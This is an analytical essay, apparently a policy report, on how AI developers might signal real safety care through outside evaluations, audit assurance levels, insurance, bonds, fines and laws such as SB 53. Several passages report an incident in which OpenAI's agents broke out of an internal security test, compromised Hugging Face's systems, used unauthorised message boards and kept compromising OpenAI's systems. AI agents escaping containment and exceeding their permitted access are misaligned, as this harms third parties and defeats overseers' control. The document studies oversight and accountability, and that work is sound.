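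| Clearinghouse | The clearinghouse | Companies that opt in, through a common fee | Proposal, September 2026 |

*California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the kind of case in which a common fund would help. OpenAI's models had broken out of an internal security test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR investigated using about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. The model METR used came from the same family as one involved in the attack. The gift does not show that METR's findings were biased, and without it the investigation might have been too expensive. But an assessor that needs a gift of that size from the company it is investigating is in a weak position to report findings the company would dislike.

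Making the clearinghouse voluntary could allow membership itself to distinguish careful developers from careless ones. If the assigned auditors were honest, careful developers would gain by joining and careless ones would rather stay out. But a careless developer could still buy an easier certificate elsewhere, and customers who could not tell the certificates apart would give both the same credit. Membership would therefore work as a signal only if the public learned to recognise the clearinghouse's certificate and discount the others.

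Compulsory audits avoid that difficulty but can fail if the rules define too narrowly what auditors must examine. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. The same organisation's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* adds that it is still notoriously hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. This limits how much of the Gujarat design a government could transfer to AI. A second team could catch an auditor who invented results by repeating the tests on the same version of the model, but if the tests measured the wrong thing, both teams would get the same misleading answer.

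## Signals that a careless developer would find expensive to copy

A careless developer can afford the fee for most certificates, so outsiders learn little from the payment. They learn more by asking how sending a signal could hurt a developer with something to hide. The developer would spend money, but the bigger concern is often the risk that someone will find the problem and make it public.

### Four kinds of cost

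*Decoding Intentions* (Imbrie, Daniels and Toner, 2023) applies to AI four kinds of costly signal from the study of international relations. In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) derived the four by asking whether the sender bears the cost now or later, and whether the amount depends on what the sender does afterwards. The examples in the table come from *Decoding Intentions*.

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Does later conduct change it? | AI example |
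|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, the sender pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | Now | No | Large investments in test facilities |
| Instalment | Later | No | Accounting for how data centres use their AI chips |
| Reducible | Now | Yes, the sender can earn some of it back | Investing in models that are easier to interpret |

A developer that publicly commits to a safety measure loses nothing until it breaks that commitment and somebody notices. If it keeps its test results private, it may never face any consequences for breaking the commitment.

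A pure sunk cost is the same for every developer, so paying it cannot show that a developer is careful, however large the cost is. It can even attract careless developers while deterring careful ones. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. It argues that an aggressive state would pay any sunk cost that a restrained one would, because it has more to gain from keeping its rivals calm. A careless developer may also gain more from trust than a careful one does, if trust spares it an inspection that it would fail. If trust were worth 80 to careless developers and 60 to careful ones, only careless developers would send a signal costing 70.

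Patell and Guest raise the same objection to instalment costs. But accounting for AI chips is more than an expense, because complete records could reveal a secret training run, which would matter only to a developer that had one. A developer could also stop keeping the records once people trusted it, unless a contract or law prevented this.

Reducible costs are more promising because careful developers can recover more of them. Suppose a laboratory for studying how models work internally costs 70, and a careful developer gets back 60 by finding faults early. Its net cost is then 10, while a careless developer that ignores the findings bears the full 70, which exceeds the prize of 60 in the worked example. This assumes the laboratory is useful only for safety. If a careless developer could recover 30 by using it to build more capable models, imitation would cost only 40, and the probability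 receivers assign to a developer with such a laboratory being careful would fall from 1 to 0.67.

Quek also tested how people respond to the four kinds. He asked 1,707 American adults how likely a country was to carry out a threat of war after paying, or agreeing to pay, a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. A high cost of any kind made the threat more believable, but a low cost did so only if it was reducible. The experiment didn't test whether the signals were reliable. If customers respond the same way, a careless developer might win some trust with a small investment that it expects to recover.

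### What makes an outside evaluation hard to copy

An outside evaluation is risky for a careless developer if the evaluators have deep access, choose their own tests and can publish bad results. Removing any one of these conditions can make the evaluation much easier to copy. Suppose a careless developer would lose 120 if its problems were exposed, and evaluators with deep access and a free choice of tests would find them 80% of the time. If the evaluators can publish, the developer's expected loss is 96, well above the prize of 60. If the developer sets the scope and the evaluators find the problems only 20% of the time, the expected loss falls to 24, or to 12 if the developer can also block half of the damaging reports.

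If an evaluation cost 24, some careless developers would commission one, and receivers would put the probability that an evaluated developer is careful at 0.4. If it cost 12, all careless developers would commission one, and receivers would learn nothing from it.

METR, a research organisation that tests advanced models, worked under quite different terms in three projects in 2026. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw *chains of thought*, the reasoning text a model produces before its answer. The companies decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but "had no editorial control", according to METR's description in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

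In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with similarly deep access, but this time under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR disclosed this at the top of its post, so readers could give the result less weight, but they could not tell whether OpenAI would have approved an account of a much worse result.

The third project was the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, for which OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free credits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. METR took no payment. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation would cover, and METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of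 which OpenAI had added.

These limits excluded much of what a careless developer would most want to hide. The investigators did not examine the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training, which had been going on since May, or their continued compromise of OpenAI's own systems after the period under investigation ended on 13 July. Nor did they assess OpenAI's safeguards, its planned repairs, or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. They also could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers had lost access to it too.

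OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. METR kept the right to outline the terms and to say whether OpenAI had removed anything important without explanation, and it reported that OpenAI had not. A careful developer gives up almost nothing by granting this right, and without it readers could not tell a complete report from a censored one.

METR was more concerned about losing future access than about money. It wrote that it relies on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators. It said these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Refusing payment does not make an evaluator independent if the company can decline to invite it next time.

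OpenAI was also more open than it had to be. It had planned a two-day visit, but it invited the investigators back twice and increased the number of agent transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300 after they pointed out gaps. Still, the attack was public before the report appeared, and a careless developer could have accepted the same terms without much risk to its other secrets. So the report is good evidence of what the agents did that week but much weaker evidence of how careful OpenAI is.

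OpenAI published its own findings on the same day as METR's report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR had not seen those findings in advance, and checking them was outside its remit. A reader who saw the two reports together could easily assume that METR had confirmed OpenAI's account.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

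On 7 April 2026, Anthropic published a 244-page document about Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public. *The Deferral Trap*, from the University of Maryland, explains that Anthropic considered the model's hacking abilities too advanced for a broad release. Anthropic instead gave selected technology companies access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could improve their defences before other developers had similar models.

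Holding back a finished model can be very expensive, because a developer has only a few months to earn back much of the training cost before rivals catch up. Anthropic did something similar when it delayed its first Claude chatbot until another company had released a comparable product. Imbrie and colleagues classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since said that the company lost the lead in consumer AI because of the delay, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He has an interest in saying so, and nobody can know how an earlier launch would have gone.

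Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos has at least two other explanations. A model that is supposedly too dangerous to sell sounds extremely capable, so the restriction may have been good advertising. *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a post on the blog flyingpenguin, accuses Anthropic of designing its restricted access to sell scarcity. Anthropic may also have been short of computing power. A week after the announcement, Fortune (2026) reported complaints that Claude's performance had declined, amid talk of a "compute crunch", while the company hoped to attract investors for a possible stock market listing. If Anthropic could not have served the new model to everyone, it gave up little revenue by restricting it, and a careless developer in its position would have done the same.

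The three explanations make different predictions, some of which outsiders can check.

| Evidence | Safety | Advertising | Saving computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| When access widens | When new safeguards are ready | When publicity has done its work | When the company gets more chips |
| Who gets early access | Those who maintain the most important software | Famous names and likely big customers | Few customers, with tight usage limits |
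| Outside tests of the model | Confirm the danger | Find that the company exaggerated it | Could go either way |

Access widened in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which thezvi's *AI #172* described as a "Mythos-class model, alongside strong safeguards". We would expect such a release if Anthropic had limited access for safety reasons. But Anthropic could also have acquired more computing power in the intervening two months, so the timing does not rule out a shortage as the reason for the earlier limits.

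Internal records from before April would be better evidence. The restriction was a real sacrifice if Anthropic's forecasts showed that it had enough chips for a general release and expected large profits from one, but it cost Anthropic little if they showed that it could serve only a few dozen companies anyway. An auditor with access to those forecasts could settle much of the dispute without publishing them. Anthropic's motives could also be mixed, since a restriction that protects the public can still attract customers.

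Later restrictions are harder to interpret because the government has become involved. According to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), OpenAI reportedly limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. A developer that restricts a model at officials' request may be no more careful than one that wasn't asked.

### Grades of assurance

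Outsiders who hear that a company was audited usually do not know how thorough the audit was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* reports that Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, founded Averi, a nonprofit that promotes audits but does not carry them out. Some of his co-authors work for organisations that test or insure AI systems and would gain from more demand for audits.

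| Level | Time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of the model, some internal information | Glaring gaps in documents, dangers that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, company records, staff interviews | Sloppiness, selective reporting of good test results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
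| 3, high | Several years; full access to models and decisions | Most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, even small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend Level 1 for all developers whose models are within about a year of the best, and Level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. In January 2026, they considered Levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. They thought that even with heavy investment, Level 3 might not be ready until early 2027 and Level 4 until late 2027.

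Audit grades help careful developers stand out by giving them a harder level to pass. Suppose passing Levels 1, 2 and 3 would cost a careless developer 15, 50 and 90, counting the risk of exposure, and a careful one 5, 10 and 20. If customers see only the word "audited", everyone will choose Level 1, and customers won't be able to tell the two types apart. A careful developer whose customers can see the level can choose Level 3, which a careless developer wouldn't copy because the cost of 90 exceeds the prize of 60. If Level 2 is the highest on offer, customers will believe with probability 0.83 that a developer that passes it is careful. This is the escalation described earlier, except that auditors decide what each step requires.

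An assurance level describes how much confidence to place in the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a developer's safeguards are poor. Customers therefore need to read the conclusion as well as the level. An accurate product page could still mislead them if it displayed only "Level 2".

Audits at Levels 1 and 2 are better at detecting mistakes than fraud, so until Level 3 is feasible, audits will do more to distinguish competent developers from sloppy ones than to expose deliberate safety-washing. A well-organised developer that concealed a dangerous training run might pass at Level 2, while an honest but disorganised one might fail.

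Audits can also fail by examining the wrong part of a company. Brundage and colleagues warn that a developer's most visible product may be well controlled while an internal model is much riskier. An audit of OpenAI's public products, for example, would not have covered the main model in the Hugging Face attack, a research model that the company did not intend to sell. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, and to assume the worst when it refuses access without good reason. A developer could then no longer hide a problem by calling it out of scope.

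### Insurance and posted bonds

A developer can also show confidence in its safety by agreeing to bear part of any loss. For example, it could buy insurance but pay the first 200 of any claim itself. If a careful developer has a 5% chance of a claim and a careless one has a 40% chance, this promise costs the careful developer 10 on average and the careless one 80, the same as the framework in the worked example. The promise therefore distinguishes careful developers from careless ones, provided that developers know their own risks and would still have the money when a claim arrived. Insurance that covered every claim in full at a flat price would not help to tell them apart, because it would remove one of the costs of being careless.

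An insurer that inspects developers could also charge careless ones more, and customers could ask to see the premium. The AI Underwriting Company offers a certificate for AI agents that comes with insurance. Its audit partner, Schellman, says the company tests agents against thousands of attacks based on real incidents. But for the most advanced models, Brundage and colleagues report that some insurers exclude AI-related harms altogether because the risks are new, poorly understood and possibly catastrophic. They expect audits to give insurers some of the missing data.

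A *posted bond* is money that a developer deposits with someone else and loses if it breaks a stated rule. It resembles the escrow that Patell and Guest propose for governments, in which a state would recover its assets by keeping its word. The bond works only if the expected loss exceeds what a careless developer would gain. Patell and Guest doubt that any deposit could outweigh the gains from overwhelming military power, and a developer close to dominating the AI market might also consider a large bond worth losing. An independent party would have to decide whether the developer had broken the rule.

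The size of the bond depends heavily on how often careless developers get caught. Suppose careful developers wrongly lose their bonds 2% of the time, and tying up the money costs a large developer 5% of the bond and a startup 20%, because the startup has to borrow at a higher rate.

| Chance of catching a careless developer | Bond needed | Cost to a large careless developer | Cost to a large careful developer | Cost to a careful startup |
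|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 110 | 61 | 8 | 24 |
| 10% | 400 | 60 | 28 | 88 |

When the chance of detection is 50%, careful developers of both sizes would post the bond for a prize of 60. When it is 10%, the careful startup would not, and customers might wrongly conclude that it was careless.

### Do costly signals favour rich developers?

One objection to costly signals is that they show which developers are rich rather than which are careful. A $500,000 Level 1 audit is a minor expense for a company that spends billions on data centres, but it could exceed what a startup would gain from being trusted. If the audit is also easy to pass, large careless developers will have one when small careful developers don't.

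This is a good objection to signals that work mainly because they are expensive. But the evidence from biology showed that honest signals can place little burden on an honest sender. A careful startup can let its staff speak publicly about safety, give evaluators the right to publish, and disclose every audit it has failed, all for little money. Doing the same would be much riskier for a large company with something to hide. The startup might still struggle to find an evaluator willing to work for a small fee, so a common fund or fees that rise with revenue would help.

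Customers can also allow for a developer's size when they interpret a missing signal. If hardly any startups can afford a Level 2 audit, the lack of one is almost no evidence that a particular startup is careless. It is stronger evidence against a large developer that could easily pay for the audit. A buyer who prefers whichever company has the most certificates will miss this difference.

Brundage and colleagues avoid part of the problem by focusing on developers near the frontier, few of which are poor. They also note that if audits remain voluntary, the responsible developers that pay for them may be at a disadvantage against rivals that do not. Better detection would help with both problems. In the bond example, raising the chance of catching a careless developer from 10% to 50% cuts the careful startup's cost from 88 to 24, which it can afford, and the large careful developer's cost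 from 28 to 8.

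## Legal penalties and compulsory publication

Posting a bond is voluntary, but a law can impose a similar loss on any developer that makes a false claim. Careless developers then have more to lose by copying the signals of careful ones. A law can also require every developer to publish a safety framework, but then having one no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

### How large a fine has to be

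Suppose templates and language models have cut the cost of copying a framework, k, to 15, while the prize for being believed careful, Δ, is still 60. Every careless developer then publishes one. To deter them all, a law would have to add an expected penalty of 45. If the authorities catch one false claim in ten, the fine has to be 450, or seven and a half times the prize.

Smaller fines still deter some careless developers. A fine of 100 raises the cost of copying to 25, and 60% of careless developers still publish. A fine of 300 raises the cost to 45, and only 14% publish.

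The economist Gary Becker pointed out in 1968 that a government can save money on enforcement by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. But a company cannot pay more than it has, so a startup worth 200 would treat a fine of 450 as a fine of 200 and would still gain by copying.

The fine also has to be for the false claim. Ordinary accident liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it doesn't make the framework harder to copy, because a developer owes accident victims the same amount whether or not it published one.

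Courts and regulators sometimes punish the wrong company, which makes publishing more expensive for careful developers too. The table assumes that authorities still catch one false claim in ten, and that publishing costs a careful developer 10, not counting any fine. A developer that publishes nothing gets 40.

| Careful developers wrongly fined | Fines that separate the types | Careful developer gets with a fine of 450 |
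|---|---|---|
| 0% | 450 or more | 90 |
| 2% | 450 to 2,500 | 81 |
| 5% | 450 to 1,000 | 67.5 |
| 10% | 450 to 500 | 45 |
| 12% | None | 36, so it stays silent |

When the authorities wrongly fine 12% of careful developers, any fine large enough to deter careless developers also deters careful ones. As with posted bonds, better detection is the cheaper remedy. If the authorities caught half of all false claims, a fine of 90 would deter careless developers. A careful developer with a 2% chance of a wrongful fine would then expect to lose 1.8 instead of 9.

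### When everyone has to publish

When every developer publishes a safety framework, outsiders can no longer learn anything from a developer's failure to publish one. This loss is small if nearly all developers were already publishing. Outsiders must instead learn from what each framework contains and whether the developer follows it.

One line of economic theory implies that laws compelling publication are often unnecessary. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that sellers may reveal everything voluntarily because buyers treat silence as bad news. Suppose five developers have test scores of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100, which they can hide but cannot fake. If all of them hid their scores, customers would assume the average, 60, so the developers with 80 and 100 would do better by publishing. Customers would then expect a silent developer to have 40, the average of the remaining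 three, so the developer with 60 would publish. The developer with 40 would then publish too, and customers would know that the only silent one had the worst score.

The argument fails if publishing is expensive enough. If it cost 15, the developers with 20 and 40 would both stay silent, because the better one would get 25 by publishing but 30 by letting customers assume the average of the two. The argument also fails if customers think a silent developer may never have run the test, since a developer with a bad result can then pass for one with no result. A developer may avoid running a test so that it has no bad result to hide.

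Customers also have to notice the silence and draw the right conclusion. Film studios sometimes refuse to show a film to critics before it opens, usually because it is bad. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that these films earned 10–30% more at the US box office than similar films, which suggests that many filmgoers did not take the lack of reviews as a warning.

Compulsory disclosure can help in such cases. Alan Mathios (2000) studied salad dressings before and after an American law made nutrition labels compulsory. Low-fat dressings already had labels, but the unlabelled ones varied considerably in fat. Once all of them had labels, the fattiest lost market share.

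Grossman and Milgrom's argument applies to fat content, which a laboratory can check, but not to most of a safety framework, because a careless developer can make the same promises as a careful one. It applies better to test results, if someone can confirm them.

### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, combines compulsory publication with penalties. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework and comply with it. The framework must describe their approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights, but the law sets no minimum standard for any of them. Tyler Johnston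 of the watchdog Midas Project described the requirement to Nolan as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice".

When a large developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The last item may be the most useful to outsiders, because a developer that used no outside evaluators must now disclose that. A developer may remove information to protect trade secrets or security, but it must generally explain what kind of information it removed and why. Readers will then know that something is missing, but they cannot conclude that the developer was careless, because careful developers also have secrets to protect.

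Customers learn much less about models that a developer uses only internally. The developer sends summaries of its risk assessments for these models to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which cannot exceed $1 million per violation. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments cut that maximum from $10 million and added an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The exception should mean that the state mistakenly punishes fewer careful developers, but it also gives careless ones a defence.

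Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of the incidents that developers must report. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not qualify. Most of the law's categories require death, injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. An incident can reveal carelessness long before it causes that much harm. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had originally opposed.

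The state can learn about false claims from employees. SB 53 protects staff who work on serious risks if they report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. Outside evaluators are not on that list. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI fired three safety employees for allegedly sharing confidential information with such evaluators. The three dispute the company's account, according to the Associated Press.

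*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes the law as a way to trust companies to design their own safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. It concludes that California still needs better evaluators and more information about serious incidents. Without them, the chance of catching a false claim will stay low.

### New York and the European Union

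New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Hochul's announcement gave maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also described a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, which could make the law easier to enforce than the size of the fines suggests.

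The EU AI Act, as written, is much stricter. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act lets the European Commission demand documents, test models itself and, from August 2026, impose fines. These can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to the Commission's requests.

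A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers show that they comply. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter agree to give the Commission's AI Office a safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They have to publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce risks, so the regulator may learn much more than customers do.

In August 2025, the Commission listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories to the whole code. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta had refused to sign any of the code, citing legal uncertainty. xAI and Anthropic had thus both signed the safety chapter, although Stelling and colleagues had rated their frameworks very differently. Meta's refusal is weak evidence of carelessness because the Act applies to the company anyway. The code mainly gives signatories a simpler way to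 prove compliance, which appeals to both careful and careless developers.

### Fines compared with the prize

Nobody has measured how much a reputation for care is worth to a leading developer, but we can compare these fines with a plausible figure. Suppose a company has annual revenue of $10 billion, and a reputation for care is worth 1% of that, or $100 million. If copying a framework costs the company $25 million, it would take an expected penalty of $75 million to deter it. That is three quarters of the reputation's value, the same proportion as in the worked example.

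The table also includes SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that SB 1047's penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation. The figure in the table is based on an assumed computing cost of $1 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine for one violation | Chance of being caught that would deter copying |
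|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | Too small even at 100% |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million | Too small even at 100% |
| California, SB 1047 (vetoed) | $100 million | 75% |
| EU AI Act | $300 million | 25% |

A court could find several violations of SB 53, but the fines would reach $75 million only if it found 75 and imposed the maximum for each. Even the European fine would have to be two and a half times as large if the Commission caught only one offender in ten. A company that breaks one of these laws may also lose customers if outsiders agree that it did.

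### Laws against deceptive claims

Authorities can also use older laws against misleading statements. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI was failing to follow its own policies while assuring the public that it tested models in secure environments with robust monitoring. The title page cites state laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has been transparent about the incident.

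Fines under the unfair competition law are at most $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. A false safety claim repeated in thousands of sales documents could therefore lead to far larger fines under this law than under SB 53. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida, which sued OpenAI in June under its own law on deceptive practices, is seeking up to $10,000 per violation.

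The California case also suggests that outsiders may know little about a developer's failures. According to the complaint, OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, and later admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta accuses the company of withholding details of the incidents even after it was subpoenaed. If a state that can subpoena records struggles to get them, customers have little chance of spotting a false claim on their own.

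The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Receiving a subpoena is weak evidence about whether a company is careful, because a subpoena is not a finding of wrongdoing.

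The FTC usually can't fine a company for its first deceptive claim. It normally gets an order forbidding the company from repeating the claim, and can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks that order. In 2024, for example, it accused Evolv, which sells AI-based security scanners to schools, of exaggerating how well the scanners detect weapons. The settlement barred unsupported claims and let some schools cancel their contracts, but did not include a fine. The current investigation may raise k mainly by making detection more likely, since the FTC can compare a company's public claims with its internal records.

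### Securities cases and stock listings

Investors also receive these signals, and American securities law bans misleading them. The first cases about exaggerated AI claims concerned capability rather than safety. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charges that they had claimed to use AI in ways they did not. In 2025 prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. Prosecutors alleged that he raised more than $42 million by telling investors that AI completed the app's purchases, when workers in the Philippines did so by hand.

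Investigators could check whether those AI systems existed and did what the companies claimed. It is harder to disprove a claim that a developer's safeguards are strong, but companies have paid to settle charges over more specific claims about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle SEC charges over its public statements after two 737 MAX aircraft crashed. After the first crash, Boeing said the plane was safe without disclosing that its own review had found a continuing safety problem with the flight-control software. Boeing neither admitted nor denied the charges.

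A stock listing greatly increases the possible cost of a false claim. Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each when it listed on 19 November 2026, according to the Associated Press. American law makes a company liable for a materially false statement in the document it files for such a sale, even if the mistake was innocent. If a false safety claim in that document came to light and the shares fell to 10% below the offer price, buyers could seek up to about $8 billion, which is 8,000 times SB 53's maximum fine. Most cases settle for much less, and the company can avoid damages for any part of the fall that it proves had another cause.

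A listing can raise Δ as well as k, because investors may pay more for shares in a developer they think is careful. The signal then becomes more reliable only if k rises by a larger proportion than Δ. Listed companies also protect themselves by publishing long lists of risks. When every company warns that its models might cause serious harm, investors cannot use the warning to tell which company's models are most likely to cause it.

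### Do penalties make developers promise less?

Developers can also respond to legal risk by saying less. Suppose a careful developer could add a numerical safety threshold to its framework and gain extra trust worth 8. Suppose also that there is a 2% chance that it would breach the threshold by accident or that a court would wrongly find it had. A fine of 450 would then cost it 9 on average, so it would leave the number out. With better detection and a fine of 90, the average cost would be 1.8, so it would include the number.

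SB 53 may encourage such caution. It has a good-faith exception for misleading statements, but none for a developer that fails to follow its own framework. An honest developer is therefore safer describing what it has done than promising what it will do. The developer can also easily weaken a promise, because the law lets it change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

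Courts give companies another reason to be vague. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a securities claim against Cigna, calling the general statements in the insurer's code of ethics "a textbook example of puffery", meaning they were too vague for investors to rely on. A developer that says it is deeply committed to safety takes much less legal risk than one that states how many hours it spent testing a model.

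Anthropic published a short compliance document separately from its more detailed voluntary policy, which is consistent with this objection. The only document SB 53 requires a developer to follow is its official framework, but the law's ban on misleading statements covers anything the developer says about managing catastrophic risk, including in a voluntary policy.

Outsiders lose useful information when a careful developer withdraws a promise it would have kept, but not when a careless developer withdraws one it never meant to keep. A law can limit that loss by requiring every developer to publish specific facts, such as test dates, evaluators' names and the number of serious incidents, so that a careful developer does not take on extra legal risk by being the only one to publish them.

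Some developers may resist such requirements in court. xAI has challenged another California law, which requires summaries of training data, arguing that it forces companies to speak and to reveal trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic have published their summaries without suing. The lawsuit does not show that xAI is careless, since a careful company may also have trade secrets. Sokhansanj, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that companies could use the same constitutional arguments against other transparency laws. A ruling in xAI's favour could make it harder for states to require companies to publish the facts that would help outsiders most.

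## Whether pooling is happening and whether it does harm

Cheap copying makes pooling possible, but AI developers may not be pooling in practice. Anyone who thinks they are has to accept four premises:

1. Developers differ in how careful they are.
2. Receivers reward signals of care.
3. Careless developers can copy those signals for less than the reward is worth.
4. Receivers cannot tell the copies from the originals.

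Even if all four hold, whether pooling does harm is a separate question.

### Do developers differ in care?

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 AI Safety Index compared nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June from public documents, news reports, benchmark results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against absolute standards in the areas they knew best, and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

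| Company | Published framework | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ (2.66) | B− | B− | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C (2.01) | C | C | C− | D |
| Meta | Yes | D+ (1.32) | C− | D− | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | No | D− (0.88) | D− | C− | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | D− (0.87) | D− | C− | D− | F |
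| xAI | Yes | F (0.65) | D | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | No | F (0.47) | F | D− | F | F |
| Mistral | No | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F |

"Current harms" covers safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents and military use. "Existential safety" covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The companies clearly differ, but a single scale from careless to careful describes them poorly. Anthropic got a B for governance and a D+ for existential safety. Alibaba did better than Meta on current harms and worse on governance. Companies also change. Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth since the previous edition, in winter 2025, and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

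The two-type model can survive this objection if we apply it to each risk separately and at a single point in time. Signals then go out of date, however, because a developer may become less careful while its three-year certificate is still valid.

*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as agents, with the worst results among open-weight models, which anyone can download. This is only indirect evidence about developers, because a careful developer can still release a model that misbehaves.

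For the largest risks, the first premise is doubtful. No company scored above D+ on existential safety. One of the institute's reviewers thought companies invited the charge of safety-washing by promoting their products as safer than others when the products differed only marginally on these risks. If no developer is careful to keep control of its models, there is nobody for careless ones to imitate, and the problem is that the whole industry overstates its safety.

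### Do people reward labels?

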